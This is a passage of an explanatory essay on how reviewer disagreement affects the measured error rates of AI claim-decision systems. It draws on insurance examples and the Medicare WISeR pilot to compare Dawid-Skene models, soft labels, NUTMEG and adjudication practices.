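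Financial incentives can also distort the figures. In January 2026, Medicare began a pilot called WISeR, in which companies use AI to process requests for treatment in six states. The digital rights group EFF criticises the pilot because the companies earn money by averting spending, although a clinician must review every refusal. In Texas, about 62% of requests were approved at first, rising to 84% after physicians reviewed the rest, according to Washington Post figures in Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Physicians therefore reversed about 58% of the initial non-approvals. This reversal rate is a reason to investigate, but it isn't the system's error rate, because nobody reviewed the approvals in the same way and some requests may have lacked documents at first.

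Medicare's administrators have promised audits and a performance measure based on accuracy. In a letter, the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) asks what that measure is and when the public will see the first audit. If the measure were the share of refusals that physicians reverse, a company could improve its score by persuading its physicians to reverse fewer. A blind audit of randomly chosen refusals and approvals would be much harder to manipulate.

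## When reviewers disagree with one another

The eighth condition is that corrections converge on one answer. Ten handlers may disagree about the claim for the pipe that dripped for nine days, and then the AI's measured error rate depends on who checks it. Suppose the AI refuses all 100 such claims in a month, and handlers working alone would refuse half. A blind audit would count about 50 errors. It would also count about 50 if the AI paid all 100, so retraining the AI to pay them wouldn't lower the count.

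### Four causes of conflicting answers

| Cause | A claim that shows it | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A slip | One handler reads the date of purchase as the date of the theft, and refuses the claim because the policy had not started | Correct the answer |
| An unclear guideline | The claims guide says to deduct for wear on "older" floors, and handlers disagree about whether six years is old | Rewrite the guideline |
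| An ambiguous case | A photo shows a stain that could come from an insured leak or from condensation, and the owner has since replaced the wall | Preserve the split |
| A difference in values | A customer of 20 years forgot to declare a small earlier claim. Some handlers would forgive her, and others think that unfair to customers who declared everything | Decide by a legitimate rule |

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, separates errors such as attention slips from plausible differences between people who are doing their best. Plank calls these differences "variation", because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be valid. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, treat disagreement from slips and unclear guidelines as noise to remove, and disagreement from ambiguity and personal beliefs as signal to keep.

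Even when the disagreement is kept on record, the customer still needs one decision. When handlers differ in their values, a majority vote among them is a poor way to make it, because nobody chose them to speak for customers. A claims committee that publishes its rule and applies it to everyone has a better right to decide. The dripping pipe case also needs a rule, and the law may supply one, because many legal systems interpret unclear wording in a standard contract against the company that wrote it.

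Disagreement between reviewers isn't enough to show why they disagree. Gruber and colleagues warn of a circular argument in which people take disagreement as proof that a task is subjective, then use the task's subjectivity to explain the disagreement. They point to work by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, who collected an explanation with each label and then a second round of judgments on whether the labels were valid. An insurer could do the same. If a handler withdraws her answer after a colleague points to the date, her answer was a slip.

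To find unclear guidelines, Kraus and Kroll recommend small pilot studies. They also advise against measuring agreement as a plain percentage. Two handlers who each refuse 10% of claims at random will agree on 82% of them. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The two random handlers score zero.

Higher agreement isn't always an improvement, though. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers who defined television violence so strictly that their raters agreed closely, but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, also found that more precise guidelines removed disagreement without improving quality, because the guidelines forced people to make choices they might not think valid. If the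 insurer's guide defined "gradual" as more than seven days, its handlers would agree about the pipe, but the customer's policy still wouldn't include that definition.

### Assuming one true answer

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often the people who compile patient records make mistakes, without having the true answers to check against. Their model assumes that every case has one true answer and that, given this answer, reviewers make mistakes independently. It estimates the answers and the reviewers' reliability together.

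1. For each claim, take the share of handlers who gave an answer as the probability that it is true.
2. Use those probabilities to estimate how common each true answer is, and how often each handler gives each answer when a given one is true.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probabilities for every claim, so that reliable handlers count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

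In step 3, the probability that *t* is the true answer is proportional to

*p*(*t*) × *e*₁(*a*₁ | *t*) × *e*₂(*a*₂ | *t*) × …

where *p*(*t*) is how common *t* is, and *e*₁(*a*₁ | *t*) is the chance that the first handler gives the answer she gave if *t* is true.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla read the same 100 claims blind. They all agree on 45. Ana disagrees with the other two on 13, Ben on 21 and Carla on 21. Assume that half the claims deserve refusal and that each handler is equally accurate on those that do and those that don't. The first round puts Ana's accuracy at 77% and the others' at 75%. Ana's answers therefore count for slightly more in the next round, which raises her estimated accuracy again. Dawid and Skene describe the method as "slow but sure", and here it takes about ten rounds before the model starts to rate Ana's answer as the more likely one on the 13 claims where she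 stands alone. The estimates eventually settle at 90% for Ana and 70% for Ben and Carla.

If those estimates are right, following the model gives the correct answer on 90 claims, compared with 87 for a majority vote. The insurer has also learned that Ana is its best handler, without paying a senior colleague to decide any claims. Few methods do better when a correct answer exists and some reviewers are careless.

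The model is overconfident when the handlers genuinely disagree. If it estimates that ten handlers are each 90% accurate, every extra vote on one side multiplies the odds by nine. A six-to-four split has two extra votes, so the odds become 81 to 1 and the model gives the majority answer a probability of almost 99%.

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, found this in two sets of conversations that large groups had rated safe or unsafe. The Dawid-Skene model gave its answer a probability above 99% on 92% of the conversations in one set and 98% in the other. It attributed the "safe" votes to poor rater ability, estimating that people recognised a truly safe conversation only 50% to 61% of the time. Kohli compared the results with the raw votes, so the test shows how thoroughly the model removes disagreement, but not whether the model's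 results or the raw votes are closer to the truth.

The model can also underweight an informed minority. Suppose seven of ten handlers still apply an outdated exclusion, and three have read the new policy template. Because the seven agree with one another, the model rates them as reliable and the three as less reliable, so the three's answers count for less on other claims too. The model assumes that handlers make mistakes independently, but the seven share the same mistake, and more votes from the same office won't fix that. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, found a similar effect in simulations with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group. As the groups differed on more items, majority voting, Dawid-Skene and three related methods increasingly missed the minority's answer.

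### Keeping the split

The alternative is to store a *soft label*, such as "60% refuse, 40% pay", instead of the majority answer alone, which is a *hard label*. Aroyo and Welty argue for this based on their work on medical text. They asked people how two terms in a sentence were related. When a sentence called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, everyone chose "treats". Another sentence said that, while antibiotics were scarce, DDT was used against the insects that spread typhus. People disagreed about how, if at all, it related antibiotics to typhus. Their disagreement shows that the sentence is a vague example, and a hard label would hide that.

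The case for soft labels is clearest when we score a model. *Log loss* is the average of −ln(*p*) over the reviewers' answers, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each answer. Suppose ten reviewers split six to four, and two models both prefer the majority answer.

| Probability of the majority answer | Correct under majority scoring? | Log loss against the majority answer | Log loss against all ten answers |
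| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | Yes | 0.05 | 1.23 |
| 60% | Yes | 0.51 | 0.67 |

The last figure in the top row is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 3.00. The second term is large because the model gave the other answer a probability of only 5%, and four reviewers chose it. No model can score below 0.67 on this split. Researchers call the excess over that minimum, here 0.56, the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*.

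Which model is better depends on why the four reviewers disagreed. If the stain really could be either a leak or condensation, 60% is the more accurate level of confidence, but if the reviewers disagreed because they misread a date, 95% is more accurate.

A soft label therefore preserves mistakes along with real variation. If each of ten handlers has a 3% chance of making a mistake on a clear claim, at least one will do so on about 26% of such claims, and a model trained on their answers will learn to be uncertain about claims that are clear. Soft labels also give too little weight to an informed minority. With the outdated exclusion, the soft label puts 70% on the wrong answer. Aroyo and Welty filter out unreliable workers, but their test flags anyone who regularly disagrees with the crowd and doesn't generally agree with any other worker, which also describes a lone expert. Plank lists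 distinguishing errors from real variation as an open challenge.

### What models learn from soft labels

In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of model on majority labels and on soft labels for three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating politeness, and classifying hard-to-recognise images.

| Task | Answers per item | KL divergence, majority labels | KL divergence, soft labels | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels |
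| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence pairs | 100 | 0.367 | 0.319 | 51.8% | 55.3% |
| Politeness | 6.7 | 0.430 | 0.361 | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Images | 50 | 0.596 | 0.406 | 78.5% | 78.1% |

Soft labels brought the models closer to people's answers on every task without significantly reducing accuracy on any. The three falls in KL divergence in the table average about 20%. The paper's abstract gives the average as 32%, which is the figure for images alone.

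Kohli tested whether simply reducing overconfidence would work as well as soft labels, using *label smoothing* on the sentence pairs. This method moves a fixed share of probability away from the majority answer on every item and needs no extra annotators. Smoothing brought the model closer to people's answers, reducing KL divergence from 0.226 to 0.175 at best, compared with 0.136 for soft labels. But it didn't help the model recognise which items people disagreed about. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and people's was 0.49 with majority labels, 0.45 to 0.49 with smoothing, and 0.64 with soft labels. An insurer deciding which claims need a second opinion needs a model that can recognise likely disagreement, and only soft labels, which use people's actual answers, improved that ability.

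In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), soft labels raised accuracy by 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points on a set of ambiguous images, beyond any gain from correcting the majority label. The gain was smaller on a set of mostly clear images.

A company can use soft labels even if its training software accepts only hard ones. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) drew one person's answer at random for each image on every pass through the data and trained on it as a hard label. With about 50 answers per image, log loss was 0.505 for this method, 0.510 for soft labels and 0.728 for majority labels. With only five answers per image, sampling did slightly better than soft labels (0.560 against 0.586), though five runs are too few to be confident of that difference. Accuracy fell to 12% when the researchers shuffled these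 sets of answers among the images, so the benefit comes from knowing how people split on each particular image.

Another option is to treat each person's answer as a separate training example. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (Kang and Mussmann, 2026) reports that this method and soft labels both beat more complicated methods in a large comparison by Kurniawan and colleagues.

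A model trained on soft labels can look worse on ordinary measures. Inoshita and Ueno built a model of emotions in Reddit comments that came closer to annotators' answers than competing models did. But its calibration error against the majority label was 0.193, compared with 0.061 for a simple model trained on majority labels. Rescaling the probabilities moved the two measures in opposite directions. A team should therefore choose its target before it compares models, or report both measures.

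Kang and Mussmann keep the majority answer but penalize a mistake more when reviewers agree. If *y* people say yes and *n* say no, the penalty is the absolute value of ln((*y* + 1) / (*n* + 1)), so a mistake on a ten-to-nil case is penalized about seven times as much as one on a six-to-four case. A model that misjudged 5.3% of online comments received only 1.8% of the possible penalty, because most of its errors were on comments that people disagreed about. Training on these penalties gave inconsistent benefits. The measure suits content moderation better than insurance, where a customer whose claim is wrongly refused loses the same amount however much the handlers disagreed.

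### Separating noise from real variation

Ivey and colleagues try to combine the two treatments. Their model, NUTMEG, estimates each reviewer's reliability, as Dawid and Skene's does, but allows each group of reviewers to have its own true answer. It keeps both answers if surveyors consistently read water damage one way and general handlers another, but gives less weight to the answers of a surveyor who disagrees with everybody at random.

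In the simulations, NUTMEG's reliability estimates correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a leading single-answer method. On real politeness ratings, models trained on NUTMEG's output predicted each group's answers better than models trained on majority labels or on every individual answer. On offensiveness ratings, the methods did not differ significantly. Ivey and colleagues suspect that group membership didn't explain the disagreement in those ratings.

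The insurer would have to choose the groups, and an expert who is the only member of her group can still be outvoted. NUTMEG also can't show whether the surveyors or the general handlers are right. To settle that, someone has to *adjudicate*, which means examining the conflicting answers and deciding between them. Kraus and Kroll describe two common ways to do this: the reviewers discuss the case until they agree, or another person judges it independently.

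Discussion works well for resolving slips, because one reviewer can show another the date on the invoice. It works less well for differences in values, since the most senior or most stubborn person may win. An independent adjudicator avoids that pressure, but if she relies on the same outdated exclusion as the majority, she will repeat their mistake. She should therefore see the reasons and the policy as well as the votes. The insurer should store her decision alongside the original answers without overwriting them. Otherwise, it can't later tell whether reviewers were unanimous or split six to four on a claim, or find out which guideline caused the split.

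### How many reviewers a case needs

Suppose handlers are evenly divided on 10% of claims and would agree on the rest if they made no mistakes, but each has a 3% chance of a slip on any of those remaining claims. If two handlers read every claim without seeing each other's decisions, they will disagree on about 10% of claims, and slips will cause about half of those disagreements. If five handlers do the same, 89% of the three-to-two splits will be on claims where opinion is really divided. A single dissenter among the five is still weak evidence that opinion is divided.

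The insurer can save money by starting with two readers for each claim and adding three more only when the first two disagree. For 500 claims, this takes about 1,150 readings instead of 2,500. But it misses half of the divided claims, because two people drawn from an evenly divided office agree half the time.

Measuring the size of a split takes more people than detecting one. If six of ten handlers refuse a claim, the share of a much larger group who would refuse it could be anywhere from 31% to 83%. Kohli measured how much of the benefit of having 100 annotators label the sentence pairs remains with fewer annotators.

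| Annotators per item | Matching people's answers | Matching people's level of disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |

A few people are enough to estimate how popular the leading answer is, but it takes more people for the less common answers to show up. Aroyo and Welty found that the distribution of answers settled at around 15 people per sentence. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) puts the useful maximum at 20 people for measuring polarisation between groups. These thresholds come from language tasks and may differ for claims.

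Picking up the view of a small group takes even more readers. In Ivey and colleagues' simulations, five answers per item recovered, with 92% accuracy, the view of a group that made up 30% of annotators, but a group that made up 10% needed more than 15. Five people drawn at random will include nobody from the 10% group 59% of the time. If the insurer knows that a few handlers have specialist knowledge, making sure one of them reads the claim takes less work than adding more readers.

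Having 20 handlers read the same claim costs €200 at €10 a reading, as much as a wrong decision, so it isn't worth doing for ordinary claims. It is worth doing for the dripping pipe because the same question comes up 100 times a month. The insurer would learn from 20 blind readings of one typical claim whether it has a few careless handlers or a clause that needs a ruling.

### Showing a split to the next reviewer

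Once the insurer has a reliable record, it can show the split as a form of uncertainty. A handler who opens a new dripping-pipe claim might see that, of ten colleagues who judged a similar claim without the AI's help, six refused it and four paid, along with the main reason on each side. This could be useful when the AI is 95% confident, since it may have learned the majority answer without learning that reviewers disagreed.

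The soft-label experiments tested models, so the benefit to reviewers of seeing a split is unproven. The closest evidence is the experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in which people relied less on an extreme analysis when they saw it beside others. Those people also saw the choices behind the analyses, which gave them more information than a count of votes would.

A handler may also misread "60% refused" as a 60% chance that refusal is right. That reading would be badly mistaken for the outdated exclusion, where seven of ten handlers are wrong. Showing reasons helps, because "three handlers cite the new template" gives her something to check. If the split comes from different values, showing it encourages each handler to follow her own values. Once a committee has set a rule, the screen should show that rule instead of the split.

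Showing handlers how earlier reviewers split can also distort the record of their disagreement. Suppose handlers are evenly divided, but the first ten happen to split six to four for refusal. If another 90 decide without seeing that split, the expected total is 51 refusals out of 100. If those 90 see it first, and each has a 30% chance of following the majority, the expected total is about 65. It would then look to the insurer as if handlers clearly preferred refusal, although their opinions hadn't changed. Schroeder and colleagues saw agreement rise in a similar way when crowdworkers could see GPT-4's suggestions while labelling passages. It is safer to show each handler the split only after she has recorded her own answer, and to count only those first answers.

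The insurer can also use past splits without showing them to anyone. Kang and Mussmann describe work by Raghu and colleagues, who trained models to predict which medical cases experts would disagree about, so those cases could get a second opinion. Predicting disagreement directly worked better than inferring it from a classifier's confidence. An insurer could train a similar model on its blind readings and send the claims most likely to divide its handlers to a second person. That person would read them without seeing the first answer or the split.
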